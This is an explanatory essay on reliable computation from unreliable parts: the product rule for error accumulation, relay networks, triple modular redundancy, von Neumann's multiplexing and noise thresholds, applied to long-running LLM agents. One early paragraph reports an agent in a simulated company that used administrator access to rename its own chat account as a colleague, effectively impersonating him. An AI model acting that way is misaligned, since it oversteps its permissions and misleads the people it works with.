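# Threshold theorems for reliable computation from unreliable components, applied to AI agents

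## Why do long chains of steps fail?

A threshold theorem states that if every part of a machine fails rarely enough, redundancy and correction can make the whole machine as reliable as its designer likes, with moderate overhead. John von Neumann gave the first such construction, for logic gates, in the 1950s, and physicists and computer scientists proved similar theorems for quantum computers in the 1990s. Software agents that run on large language models now face the same problem. They work through a task one step at a time, with some chance of error at every step, and their users want to give them tasks of thousands or even millions of steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one attempt to apply redundancy and correction to agents, in which a system of model calls finished a very long puzzle without a mistake.

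### What an agent is

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same request can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Turning the randomness off does not fully remove the variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned it off wherever a model's interface allowed it, and runs of the same task still ended differently. They point to rounding in floating-point arithmetic and changing server load as likely causes.

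An agent is a system that calls such a model over and over. The programmer Simon Willison defines it as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where a tool might be a web search, a file editor or a payment service. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates the model, which picks the next action, from the harness around it. The harness, or controller, is ordinary software that runs the tools, stores the results, retries failed calls and assembles the context, which is the text the model receives at each call. Anything the model needs to take into account about the task so far must be in the context. A mistake that gets into the context becomes an input to everything that follows.

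*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Waiting would have been sensible if the agent had asked the right person, so the later steps were worthless only because of the earlier mistakes.

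### The product rule

Take a step to be one unit of work that somebody could judge right or wrong before the next begins, and let *e* be the per-step error rate: the probability that a step comes out wrong when everything before it was right. Suppose also that any error is fatal, so that a single wrong step ruins the task. The first step succeeds with probability 1 − *e*. Given that it did, the second succeeds with probability 1 − *e*, which makes (1 − *e*)² for the pair, and a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability

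(1 − *e*)^*n*.

This rule holds even if errors at different steps are not independent, although derivations usually assume they are. Because *e* is defined above as the error rate at a step given that all earlier steps were correct, the multiplication follows from the chain rule of probability. The formula does require *e* to be the same at every step. If it varies, the formula becomes the product of the separate factors 1 − *e*₁, 1 − *e*₂ and so on.

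*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows in its derivation that the result is never larger than exp(−*en*). For small *e* the two are nearly equal, so the chance of success depends almost entirely on the product *en*, which is roughly the expected number of errors. At *e* = 0.001, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a chain of 10,000 steps succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts. For a million steps, the probability has more than 430 zeros after the decimal point.

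Turned round, the rule gives the longest chain that still succeeds with probability *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(1 − *e*), or about ln(1/*s*)/*e*.

| Per-step error rate | Longest chain with at least a 50% chance | Longest chain with at least a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68 steps | 1 step |
| 1 in 1,000 | 692 steps | 10 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 693,000 steps | about 10,050 steps |

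Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible chain only ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to make the optimistic point that a model going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step gains less than one percentage point on a short test but can finish tasks ten times as long. That is correct, but this approach depends entirely on making models more accurate. A 99% chance of getting through a million steps would require an error rate of about one in a hundred million per step.

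Researchers disagree about how well the rule describes real agents. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applied its continuous version to measurements by the evaluation group METR, with task length measured by the time a human would need. If an agent's failure rate per minute of human work is constant, the agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It then succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long. Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis of a constant failure rate, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate falls as a task proceeds.

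That conclusion may be premature too. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a curve of success against task length cannot distinguish an error rate that falls within each task from error rates that differ between tasks. If an agent errs once in ten steps on some tasks and once in a thousand on others, almost all the runs that reach fifty steps without an error are on the easier tasks. The average error rate among the remaining runs has then dropped, although no task's own rate has changed.

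In other measurements, agents do worse on long tasks than the product rule predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers ten models and 23,392 attempts, found that Qwen3 30B, a small open model, completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the product rule predicts 33.0%, but the model completed 22.2%. The paper links such gaps to agents that persist in an error once they have made one. If every error is fatal, persistence alone cannot explain the gap, because errors after the first don't change the outcome. In that case, some later part of the long tasks must have been harder even for an agent that had made no errors. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect in a simple running-sum exercise. When they replaced a model's earlier answers with correct ones, its accuracy was still lower at the hundredth turn than at the first. Injecting errors into the history lowered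 it further, except in recent models that reason at length before they answer.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. That average includes steps taken after a mistake, so it doesn't measure how *e* changes. The product rule is therefore best treated as a baseline, and the true curve may lie above or below it. If every error is fatal, none of these corrections makes a million-step chain reliable unless the error rate falls almost to zero along the way.

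### What a threshold theorem offers instead

Under the product rule, a longer chain needs more reliable parts to achieve the same overall reliability. A threshold theorem removes this requirement. Informally, there is a fixed error rate, the threshold, below which parts are good enough for a computation of any length and any desired reliability. Longer computations instead need more overhead, meaning extra parts, calls or time, but the overhead per step typically grows only as a power of the logarithm of the length. In IBM's summary of the quantum case, parts with error rates below the threshold can make up reliable circuits "of arbitrary size".

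If the overhead per step grows as the square of the logarithm of the chain's length, going from a thousand steps to a million quadruples it, because the logarithm of a million is twice the logarithm of a thousand. Under the product rule, the same extension would require parts that fail a thousand times less often.

Error correction can make a computation reliable only if three conditions hold. The first is that the parts have an error rate below a threshold. The equipment that detects and corrects errors is also made of faulty parts, and above the threshold it introduces errors faster than it removes them, so adding more of it increases the number of errors.

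The errors must also be independent enough. Two errors are independent when the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other, so the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. If two copies of a part each fail once in a thousand uses, independently, they fail together once in a million. If they fail for a common cause, such as a confusing input that misleads both, they may fail together once in a thousand, and the second copy then does not improve reliability. This independence is needed between copies that do the same work, although the product rule did not require it between successive steps.

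Some threshold theorems tolerate correlated errors. *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with long-range correlated noise* (Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill, 2005) proved that arbitrarily long quantum computations remain possible when noise acts jointly on pairs of quantum bits, the elementary units of a quantum computer. The joint noise must be weak and mostly local, meaning that in *D* spatial dimensions it must fall off faster than 1/*r*^*D*, where *r* is the distance between the two quantum bits. But adding more copies does not help against a cause that strikes every copy at once with a fixed probability.

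Finally, correction has to run throughout the computation, because errors accumulate and a check at the end comes too late. A machine with several copies of each signal can recover the right value while a minority of the copies are wrong. Once most are wrong, the same procedure restores the wrong value.

Agents often fail to meet this last condition even when they have what they need to meet it. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The decisive fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents correct their own errors. The results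 do suggest that much of the information needed for correction is already available but goes unused.

### Error-free, correct and consistent

People who call an agent reliable may mean any of three things. They may mean that it completes a run without any errors, the probability of which is given by the product rule. They may mean that its final result is correct, even if it made errors along the way. Or they may mean that it is consistent, reaching the same outcome each time it attempts the same task.

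*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) shows that an agent can reach a correct result without an error-free run. The benchmark joins tasks into long chains in which later parts depend on earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed the individual parts 94.9% of the time, so the product rule predicts success on about 35% of twenty-part chains, but it passed 72.7%. The grading explains some of the gap, because it checks only the final answer and state and the earlier results that later parts depend on. An agent can therefore make an intermediate mistake and still pass. The paper also credits the agents with real competence at long chains, but a pass doesn't show that an agent completed all twenty parts without error.

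Threshold theorems show how a system can produce a correct output even though its components keep failing, because correction stops the failures from reaching it. An agent could work the same way. Individual model calls may err often, but the run has "zero errors" if the answer the controller accepts at each step is correct.

Consistency needs its own measure. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, five times per task. GAIA asks questions that require web research and work with files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. They define outcome consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and then average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds in half of its runs.

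Accuracy rose steadily across the two years, but consistency barely improved. On τ-bench, the group's online *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists a success rate of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.761 for Claude 3 Haiku, and 79.5% and 0.829 for GPT-5.5, a much newer model. The comparison is unusually fair because the consistency formula treats successes and failures alike, and the older model's success rate equals the newer one's failure rate. With five runs per task, these scores mean that two randomly chosen runs of the same task ended differently about 15% of the time for the older model and 11% for the newer one. The tracker's GAIA page lists the same consistency, 0.84, for the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%). GPT-5.5, at 62.8% accuracy, scores only 0.60, which means about a quarter of its pairs of runs ended differently.

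The models may still have improved. One that used to fail every time and now succeeds every time is far more useful but no more consistent. The scores do show, however, that success rates can rise without behaviour becoming more repeatable, and repeatable behaviour isn't necessarily correct. Repeatability can even make redundancy less effective. If an agent fails only on some runs, further attempts can help, but repetition won't correct a mistake it makes every time.

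Under the product rule, halving a model's error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete reliably, but a limit remains. Under a threshold theorem, an agent could run reliably for arbitrarily many steps if its model calls were accurate enough, their failures independent enough and errors corrected soon enough. Can agents meet these conditions?

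## What does redundancy buy when parts fail independently?

Redundancy is easiest to analyse when failures are independent, and engineers had worked out most of the mathematics for that case by the early 1960s. Suppose a system has *n* parts, and part *i* has reliability *R*ᵢ, the probability that it works for the whole mission. The system's reliability then depends on how many of the parts have to work.

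If all of them must work, the parts are in series, and the system's reliability is

*R*₁ × *R*₂ × … × *R*ₙ.

This is the product rule again, except that reliabilities measured separately for each part can only be multiplied if the failures are independent.

If a single working part is enough, the parts are in parallel. The system then fails only when every part does, and its reliability is

1 − (1 − *R*₁)(1 − *R*₂)…(1 − *R*ₙ).

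A *k*-out-of-*n* system lies between these extremes and works if at least *k* of its *n* parts work. When every part has the same reliability *R*, the system's reliability is

the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) *R*^*i* (1 − *R*)^(*n* − *i*),

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* parts out of *n*. Each term is the probability that exactly *i* parts work. Setting *k* = *n* gives the series formula and *k* = 1 the parallel one. The choice of *k* matters a great deal. Five parts with a reliability of 0.9 make a system that works 99.999% of the time if one part is enough, 99.1% if three have to work, and 59.0% if all five do.

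### Parts that stop and parts that give wrong answers

The right value of *k* depends on how the parts fail. Some parts stop or raise an alarm when they fail. The system can ignore them and use any part that still works, so the parallel formula applies. Other parts fail by giving a wrong answer that looks like a right one. If a ship's navigator has two chronometers and they disagree, the navigator knows that something is wrong but not which one to use. With three, the navigator can use the two that agree. To survive *f* failures, a system needs *f* + 1 parts if failed parts stop or raise an alarm, and 2*f* + 1 if they give wrong answers and the system takes a majority vote.

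Spacecraft designers have used both arrangements. NASA describes computers with two memories that read from one until they detect an error, then switch to the other. They keep working unless both memories fail at the same storage location. Other designs, such as the onboard processor for the OAO-B astronomy satellite, keep unpowered spares and switch one on when a working unit fails permanently. Both methods need a way to detect the fault. For logic circuits, a popular alternative was to build three copies and take a majority vote.

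Agents fail in both ways too. If a web search times out, the controller can detect the failure and retry. But a model call can return a well-formed wrong answer, and nothing in that answer may distinguish it from a correct one.

### Moore and Shannon's relays

A relay is a switch in which current through a coil moves a metal contact, which closes or opens another circuit. The contact can fail by staying open when it should close, or by staying closed when it should open. Two relays in series make a false connection less likely, because both would have to be wrongly closed, but they make a missed connection more likely. Two in parallel have the opposite effect.

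Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed how to protect against both failures at once. Their idea was to replace each relay with a network of relays that has one input and one output terminal. The same signal operates every relay in the network, and each contact is closed with probability *p*, independently of the others. As *Brick-wall lattice paths and applications* (2018) sets out, the probability that a network of *m* relays connects its terminals is then

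*h*(*p*) = the sum, for *k* from 0 to *m*, of *N*ₖ *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*m* − *k*),

where *N*ₖ is the number of ways in which exactly *k* closed contacts can complete the connection. A good network makes *h*(*p*) close to 1 at the value of *p* that applies when the signal is on, and close to 0 at the value that applies when it is off.

The simplest useful case has four relays, arranged as two series pairs side by side. A pair conducts with probability *p*², so the network conducts with probability

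*h*(*p*) = 1 − (1 − *p*²)² = 2*p*² − *p*⁴.

If each relay closes 99% of the time when the signal is on and 1% of the time when it is off, the network misses a connection about 4 times in 10,000 and makes a false one about 2 times in 10,000. A single relay makes each kind of error 100 times in 10,000.

The graph of *h*(*p*) against *p* is S-shaped. It lies below the diagonal until *p* reaches about 0.618, so in that range the network is less likely to conduct than a single relay. Between there and *p* = 1 it lies above the diagonal, and the network is more likely to conduct. Moore and Shannon built larger networks by replacing each relay with a copy of the network, which *Fast Reliability Ranking of Matchstick Minimal Networks* (2019) calls "composition". Doing this once to the four-relay network produces a sixteen-relay network and reduces missed connections to about 6 in 10 million and false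 ones to about 8 in 100 million. Each further round makes the S steeper and closer to a step.

The method also works for very bad relays. Suppose a relay closes 90% of the time when the signal is on and 60% of the time when it is off, so it is wrong more often than right in the off state. A string of fifteen such relays in series conducts with probability 0.9^15, or about 0.21, when the signal is on, and 0.6^15, or about 0.0005, when it is off. The first probability is more than 400 times the second, compared with one and a half times for a single relay. Connecting 25 of these strings in parallel raises both probabilities, so the complete network of 375 relays conducts 99.7% of the time when the signal is on and 1.2% of the time when it is off.

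Longer strings can make the ratio arbitrarily large if the relay is more likely to close with the signal on than off. If it is less likely to close with the signal on, the designer can treat it as a switch that works in reverse. The method fails only when the relay closes equally often in both cases, because its contact carries no information about the signal. There is therefore no threshold for relay reliability, and Moore and Shannon could claim arbitrarily reliable circuits "regardless of how unreliable the original relays are".

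However, the result depends on the idealised assumption that the wires never fail and the signal reaches every coil correctly. The wiring pattern corrects the errors, so only the relays are unreliable. In circuits of logic gates, the gates that correct errors can also fail, and a threshold appears.

Relay networks can also require many contacts. A network that works despite any *w* faulty contacts needs at least *w* + 1 contacts on every path between its terminals, or *w* false closures could connect them. It also needs at least *w* + 1 contacts in every set whose opening would disconnect the terminals. The MIT progress report *Processing and Transmission of Information* shows that the smallest such replacement for a single relay has (*w* + 1)² contacts. Tolerating any one fault therefore takes at least four relays, and tolerating any nine takes at least a hundred.

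The report contrasts these relay networks with communication over a noisy channel, where Shannon had proved that a fixed proportion of redundancy is enough for any desired reliability. His theorem assumes that the machines encoding and decoding the message make no errors. In the relay networks, the computing parts themselves can fail, so the redundancy has to keep growing as the required reliability rises.

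### Triple modular redundancy

Triple modular redundancy (TMR) applies the 2-out-of-3 rule to whole units of a computer. Three identical modules receive the same input, and a voter passes on the output that at least two of them produce. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed TMR for space and military computers that nobody could repair during a mission. A typical requirement was a 95% chance of running for about a hundred hours, roughly the average time existing systems ran before failing. To meet it without redundancy, every component would have had to last about twenty times as long.

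If the voter is perfect and each module has reliability *R*, the trio works when all three modules work (probability *R*³) or exactly two do (probability 3*R*²(1 − *R*)). Together these give

*R*³ + 3*R*²(1 − *R*) = 3*R*² − 2*R*³.

The gain over a single module is this figure minus *R*, which factorises as *R*(1 − *R*)(2*R* − 1). It is positive only if *R* is greater than 0.5. At 0.5 the trio is no better than one module, and below that it is worse, because the majority is then usually wrong. The benefit is large for very reliable modules. If a module fails with probability *q*, the trio fails with probability about 3*q*², so one failure in a thousand becomes three in a million. Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded that redundancy acts as a "lever" on a system that is already reliable but can harm one that is not.

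The same lever explains an odd fact about lifetimes. Suppose each module fails at a constant rate λ, so that it survives to time *t* with probability exp(−λ*t*) and lasts 1/λ on average. The trio survives with probability 3 exp(−2λ*t*) − 2 exp(−3λ*t*). Its average lifetime is the area under that curve,

3/(2λ) − 2/(3λ) = 5/(6λ),

which is a sixth *shorter* than a single module's. With three modules running, the first failure comes after 1/(3λ) on average. The next comes after a further 1/(2λ), and it ends the mission even though one module still works.

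TMR is still better for short missions. On a mission a tenth as long as a module's average life, a single module fails 9.5% of the time and a TMR system fails 2.5% of the time. The advantage disappears at about 69% of the average life, when a module's reliability has dropped to one half.

Replacing failed modules makes a redundant system last much longer. Lyons and Vanderkulk noted that a suitably modified voter can show which module disagreed, and that a technician could replace it while the computer kept running. If modules last 1,000 hours on average and replacing one takes 10, and repair times vary randomly in the same way as lifetimes, the trio's average life rises from 833 hours to 17,500. The modules are no more reliable than before, but the trio now fails only if a second module fails before the first is replaced.

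### How finely to divide the system

A designer who triplicates every part of a system still has to decide where to vote on the copies' outputs. Without redundancy, a system of 1,000 modules in series, each with reliability 0.999, works with probability 0.999^1000, or 36.8%.

One option is to build three complete systems and vote on their final outputs. Putting *R* = 0.368 into the formula gives 3(0.368)² − 2(0.368)³, or about 30.6%. This design uses 3,000 modules and is less reliable than a single system, because each copy's reliability is below the break-even point of 0.5.

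The other option is to triplicate each module and vote after every one. A trio has reliability 3(0.999)² − 2(0.999)³ = 0.999997, and a chain of 1,000 trios works with probability 0.999997^1000, or 99.7%. Both designs use 3,000 modules of the same quality, and about three of them fail on an average mission. Voting after every module is more reliable because the system fails only if two failures hit the same trio. With a single vote at the end, any failure spoils its whole copy, and two spoiled copies ruin the result.

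Intermediate designs have intermediate results. In the following table, the modules form blocks of equal size, the designer triplicates each block, and the voters are perfect.

| Modules in each block | Number of blocks | Chance that the system works |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 30.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 77.3% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 99.7% |

Correction therefore has to be frequent enough that each block is very likely to be right on its own. The designers of the Saturn V rocket's guidance computer followed this principle by dividing its triplicated logic into seven modules with voters between them, instead of comparing three complete computers at the end.

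All these figures depend heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If a tenth of each module's failures had a common cause that struck all three copies at once, the best design in the table would work about 90% of the time instead of 99.7%, and common causes would account for nearly all of its failures. Copies of one program, for instance, share all its bugs, and even programs written separately can fail on the same inputs.

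### When the voters fail too

Real voters also fail. Suppose each of the 1,000 trios has one voter with the same 0.999 reliability as a module. Any voter can pass on a wrong value, so the voters are in series, and the system's reliability falls from 99.7% to 36.7%, slightly worse than with no redundancy.

The remedy is to triplicate the voters as well. Each of the three voters receives all three outputs of one stage and feeds one of the three modules in the next. A faulty voter then spoils the input to only one module, which has the same effect as a fault in that module, and the next set of voters corrects it. Lyons and Vanderkulk calculated a result of 98.8% for these same numbers. The system still ends with three outputs, and whatever combines them has to be reliable on its own.

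Imperfect voters also limit how finely a system can usefully be divided. Smaller modules would always help if voters were perfect, but each division adds voters that can fail, and Lyons and Vanderkulk showed that reliability eventually falls to zero as the number of modules grows. Reliability is highest when each module is about as likely to fail as the voting circuits that feed it. At that point the voting equipment is as large as the three sets of modules together, so the whole computer is six times its original size. Few designers would need to go that far, since dividing the same computer into 67 modules instead of 1,000 gives 95% reliability at only 3.2 times the original size.

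A part that feeds many others is harder to protect. A computer's clock, for example, may drive hundreds of modules, and full protection would require a voter at every one of their inputs. Lyons and Vanderkulk compared triplicating the clock without adding voters, so that each clock drives one copy of every module, with using a single clock to drive all the copies. With three clocks, the failure of one leaves every trio with two working modules, and one more failure in any trio is fatal. If the clocks are equally reliable, the single clock is better for missions longer than about a fifth of the average time before one of the driven modules would fail without redundancy. In their simulation of a hypothetical computer, the most reliable of the three realistic designs triplicated some of these unvoted parts and left others single.

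Triplication lets parts of a given quality support much longer chains. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the product rule allows 692 steps before the chance of success drops below one half. With triplicated modules and voters, all of that same quality, the chain can run for about 58,000 steps. A chain of a million steps would still succeed only about six times in a million attempts. Going further takes more copies, but a voter with more inputs has more parts that can fail. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, described the resulting regress, in which a majority vote taken by unreliable parts must itself be repeated and put to a vote, and so on. He compared this to "Who will watch the watchman", and von Neumann had to avoid this regress to build reliable machines from unreliable gates.

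## How can a reliable machine be built from unreliable gates?

Von Neumann avoided the regress by designing a machine that needs no trustworthy voter. His five 1952 Caltech lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), assume that any gate can fail, including the gates that correct errors. Some signals in the machine are wrong at any moment, but correction removes errors as fast as new ones arise, so the share of wrong signals stays small however long the machine runs.

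His gates have binary inputs and a binary output. Each time a gate operates, it flips its output with probability *e*, independently of every other gate and of the state of the machine. As with Moore and Shannon's relays, a designer can reverse the roles of a component that is usually wrong, here by reading the gate's output as its opposite, so *e* need never exceed one half.

Without correction, even a very simple machine becomes useless. Von Neumann's example is a loop that stores one bit by copying it once per cycle. Let *r* be the probability that the stored bit is right. After the next cycle it is right if it was right and the gate worked, or if it was wrong and the gate flipped it back:

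*r*′ = (1 − *e*)*r* + *e*(1 − *r*).

Subtracting one half from each side gives *r*′ − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*r* − ½), so each cycle multiplies the bit's advantage over a coin toss by 1 − 2*e*. At *e* = 0.01, a bit that starts right is right 57% of the time after 100 cycles and 50.1% of the time after 300. Von Neumann described such output as irrelevant rather than incorrect, because it no longer depends on the input.

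### A vote by gates that fail

Suppose three wires ought to carry the same value and each is wrong with probability *h*, independently of the others. By the formula for triple modular redundancy, written for failures, at least two of them are wrong with probability 3*h*² − 2*h*³. A majority gate that reads the three wires gives a wrong output in two cases. Either most of its inputs are wrong and the gate works, or most are right and the gate flips the result. Adding the two probabilities gives

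*h*′ = (1 − *e*)(3*h*² − 2*h*³) + *e*(1 − 3*h*² + 2*h*³) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*h*² − 2*h*³).

A further round of voting applies the same formula to *h*′, so the long-run behaviour depends on the fixed points, where *h*′ = *h*. One of them is *h* = ½, since a majority of three coin tosses is another coin toss. Dividing out that solution leaves the quadratic (1 − 2*e*)*h*² − (1 − 2*e*)*h* + *e* = 0, with roots

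*h* = ½ [1 ± √((1 − 6*e*)/(1 − 2*e*))].

These roots are real and distinct only if *e* is below 1/6. Then, with repeated voting, any starting error below ½ converges to the smaller root. At *e* = 1/6 both roots equal ½, and at that value or above, every starting error converges to ½.

At *e* = 0.01, if 20% of the wires start out wrong, 11.2% are wrong after one round, then 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.1%, and the share settles at 1.03%. At *e* = 0.2, even if only 1% start out wrong, 20% are wrong after one round, then 26%, 30% and 33%, rising toward 50%.

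For small *e* the settled value is about *e* + 3*e*². Almost all of it is the last gate's own error, and the rest comes from pairs of wrong inputs. Voting therefore can't make a machine that reports its answer on one wire more reliable than its last gate. At *e* = 0.16, just below the threshold, the settled value is 38%, so the machine is still wrong more than a third of the time.

### From voting to computing

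The figure of 1/6 applies to wires that should agree. A computing gate combines wires that may correctly carry different values, so one wrong input can be enough to make its output wrong. Von Neumann bounded the error of such a gate by *e* + 3*h*, its own error plus the error of each input. He alternated layers of voting and computing, so that every computing gate receives wires that have just been through a vote, which leaves them with error *h*′. The error stays under control if *e* + 3*h*′ is no larger than *h*, which is possible only if *e* is below 0.0073. The threshold falls from 17% to 0.73% mostly because each round of voting must correct the errors added by a computing step as well as its own. To hold the error at 2%, the gates may fail only 0.41% of the time.

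The construction proves that errors can be controlled, but it needs far too many gates to be practical. The three inputs to each vote have to fail independently, so they must come from three separate copies of everything before them, and each additional layer triples the size of the machine. A calculation 160 layers deep would take about 2 × 10^76 gates, which von Neumann estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

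### Bundles of wires

Von Neumann's second construction, multiplexing, still alternates between computing and correcting, but it doesn't copy the whole history each time. It starts from a design that would work with perfect gates and replaces every wire with a bundle of *N* wires that should all carry the same value. The designer also chooses a tolerance, and von Neumann found 7% to be best. With that tolerance, a bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93% of its wires are on and as a 0 if at most 7% are on, and anything in between is a malfunction.

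Each gate of the original design becomes *N* gates, each of which takes one wire from every input bundle. Von Neumann called this the executive organ. He worked out the details for the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1 and can be used to build any logical function. Suppose both input bundles should be 1, but 7% of the wires in each are wrong, and gates fail with probability 0.005. The output should be 0, but a working gate outputs 1 if either input is wrong. The errors of the two bundles therefore roughly add up, and about 13.9% of the output wires are wrong.

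That is outside the tolerance, so a restoring organ follows. It splits every wire of the bundle in two, scrambles the order of the wires, and feeds them in pairs to *N* NAND gates, then repeats these steps with a second layer of gates. If a fraction *a* of the wires is on, the fraction becomes 1 − *a*² after the first layer and 2*a*² − *a*⁴ after the second. This is the S-shaped curve of Moore and Shannon's four-relay network, so fractions below 61.8% move towards 0 and fractions above it move towards 1. In the example, the fraction of wrong wires falls from 13.9% to 5.2%, even though the restoring gates fail as often as the others. The bundle is then ready for the next operation.

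The scrambling matters because the two branches of a split wire carry the same signal. If both went to the same NAND gate, the gate would invert the signal, a second layer would invert it back, and every error would remain. A fixed permutation of the wires pairs each branch with one from elsewhere in the bundle, whose errors should be unrelated. Von Neumann thought it plausible that most complicated permutations would work, but he did not prove it, and he admitted feedback makes the problem harder. When a signal returns to the gate it came from, errors can reinforce each other instead of cancelling. As a remedy, he suggested numbering the wires in binary and moving the last digit of each number to the front.

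### What reliability costs

The 5.2% in the example is an average. In a bundle of finite size, the share that is wrong varies with a standard deviation of about 0.28/√*N*, and the bundle malfunctions if that share exceeds 7%. Von Neumann calculated that this limit is 0.062√*N* standard deviations above the average. The chance of a malfunction therefore falls exponentially as *N* grows, because the tail of a normal distribution shrinks quickly. The table gives his estimates for *e* = 0.005, along with values that Michael Godfrey recalculated from the same formula for a 2010 edition.

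| Wires in a bundle | Chance of malfunction per operation (von Neumann) | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^−2 | 2.98 × 10^−2 |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10^−3 | 3.08 × 10^−3 |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10^−4 | 3.68 × 10^−4 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10^−6 | 6.10 × 10^−6 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^−10 | 2.90 × 10^−10 |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10^−19 | 9.20 × 10^−19 |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10^−23 | 5.52 × 10^−23 |

Larger bundles help only while the average stays within the tolerance, which for this design requires *e* to be below 0.0107. Above that value, the chance of a malfunction stays above a fixed minimum no matter how many wires the designer adds.

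To choose *N*, a designer first divides the acceptable chance of failure for the whole task by the number of operations, which gives the acceptable chance of failure per operation. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds, and asked for an average of eight hours between errors. The computer performs 1.4 × 10^13 operations in that time, so each may fail with a probability of about 7 × 10^−14, which requires an *N* of about 14,000. Every original gate becomes 3*N* gates, *N* for computing and 2*N* for restoring, so the computer would need about 105 million tubes instead of 2,500. Von Neumann called the technique impractical for the components of his day.

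Once the bundles are that large, though, making them 25% larger makes errors 1,600 times rarer. For a machine the size of the human nervous system running 10,000 years between serious errors, von Neumann needed a failure probability about two trillion times smaller than for the computer, but *N* only doubled, to 28,000. The bundle size grows as the logarithm of the number of operations, which is the overhead that threshold theorems establish.

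### When the logarithm is unavoidable

Von Neumann's argument for logarithmic overhead was heuristic. Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved that about *L* log *L* noisy gates can compute anything that *L* perfect gates can (Pippenger, 1986, *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*). Their restoring unit has several layers of majority gates, and each gate reads three randomly chosen wires from the previous layer. Gács (1989) states in *Self-Correcting Two-Dimensional Arrays* that such a unit takes a bundle with fewer than 30% of its wires wrong and returns one with fewer than 10% wrong, even if its gates fail 1% of the time.

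Some functions need the logarithmic factor. The parity of *n* bits, which records whether an odd number of them are 1, takes only about *n* perfect gates but on the order of *n* log *n* noisy ones. Dobrushin and Ortyukov's published proof of this lower bound was not entirely correct, and Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis gave another in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*. Intuitively, changing any one bit changes the parity, so the machine must not lose any input. If only *c* gates read an input, all of them fail together with probability *e*^*c*. With *n* inputs, that will probably happen to at least one of them unless *c* grows as log *n*.

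Parity is unusual. Pippenger's *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (1985) showed that for almost all Boolean functions, noise multiplies the number of gates needed by no more than a constant. Almost all functions of *n* inputs already need about 2^*n*/*n* gates without noise.

The delay is modest too. If gates are right at least 98.4% of the time, Pippenger's construction needs only one correcting layer for each computing layer, so the computation takes about twice as long. With more reliable gates, correction can be less frequent. Hajek and Weller (1991) note in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* that at an error rate of one in a thousand, it is enough for about 31% of the layers to be correcting layers. The best lower bound they knew was 0.2%, so the delay actually required could be far smaller.

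### How much noise is too much

Von Neumann's limits of 0.73% and 1.07% belong to his particular designs. Finding the highest error rate that any design can tolerate took several more decades, and the exact answers are for formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Hajek and Weller proved that three-input gates can compute every Boolean function reliably if *e* is below 1/6 and cannot do so otherwise. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result to gates with any odd number *k* of inputs, for which the threshold is

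½ − 2^(*k* − 2) / (*k* C(*k* − 1, (*k* − 1)/2)).

The threshold is harder to find for gates with an even number of inputs, because a majority vote among the inputs can tie. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, showed that the threshold for two-input gates, the most common case, is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%.

In these theorems, "reliable" means only that the output is right more often than not by some fixed margin, on every input and for every function. The possibility results also need gates that fail with probability exactly *e*, which Hajek and Weller call "reliably unreliable". If *e* is only an upper limit, as it would be for any real component, they could say only that the threshold for three-input gates lies between 8.4% and 16.7%.

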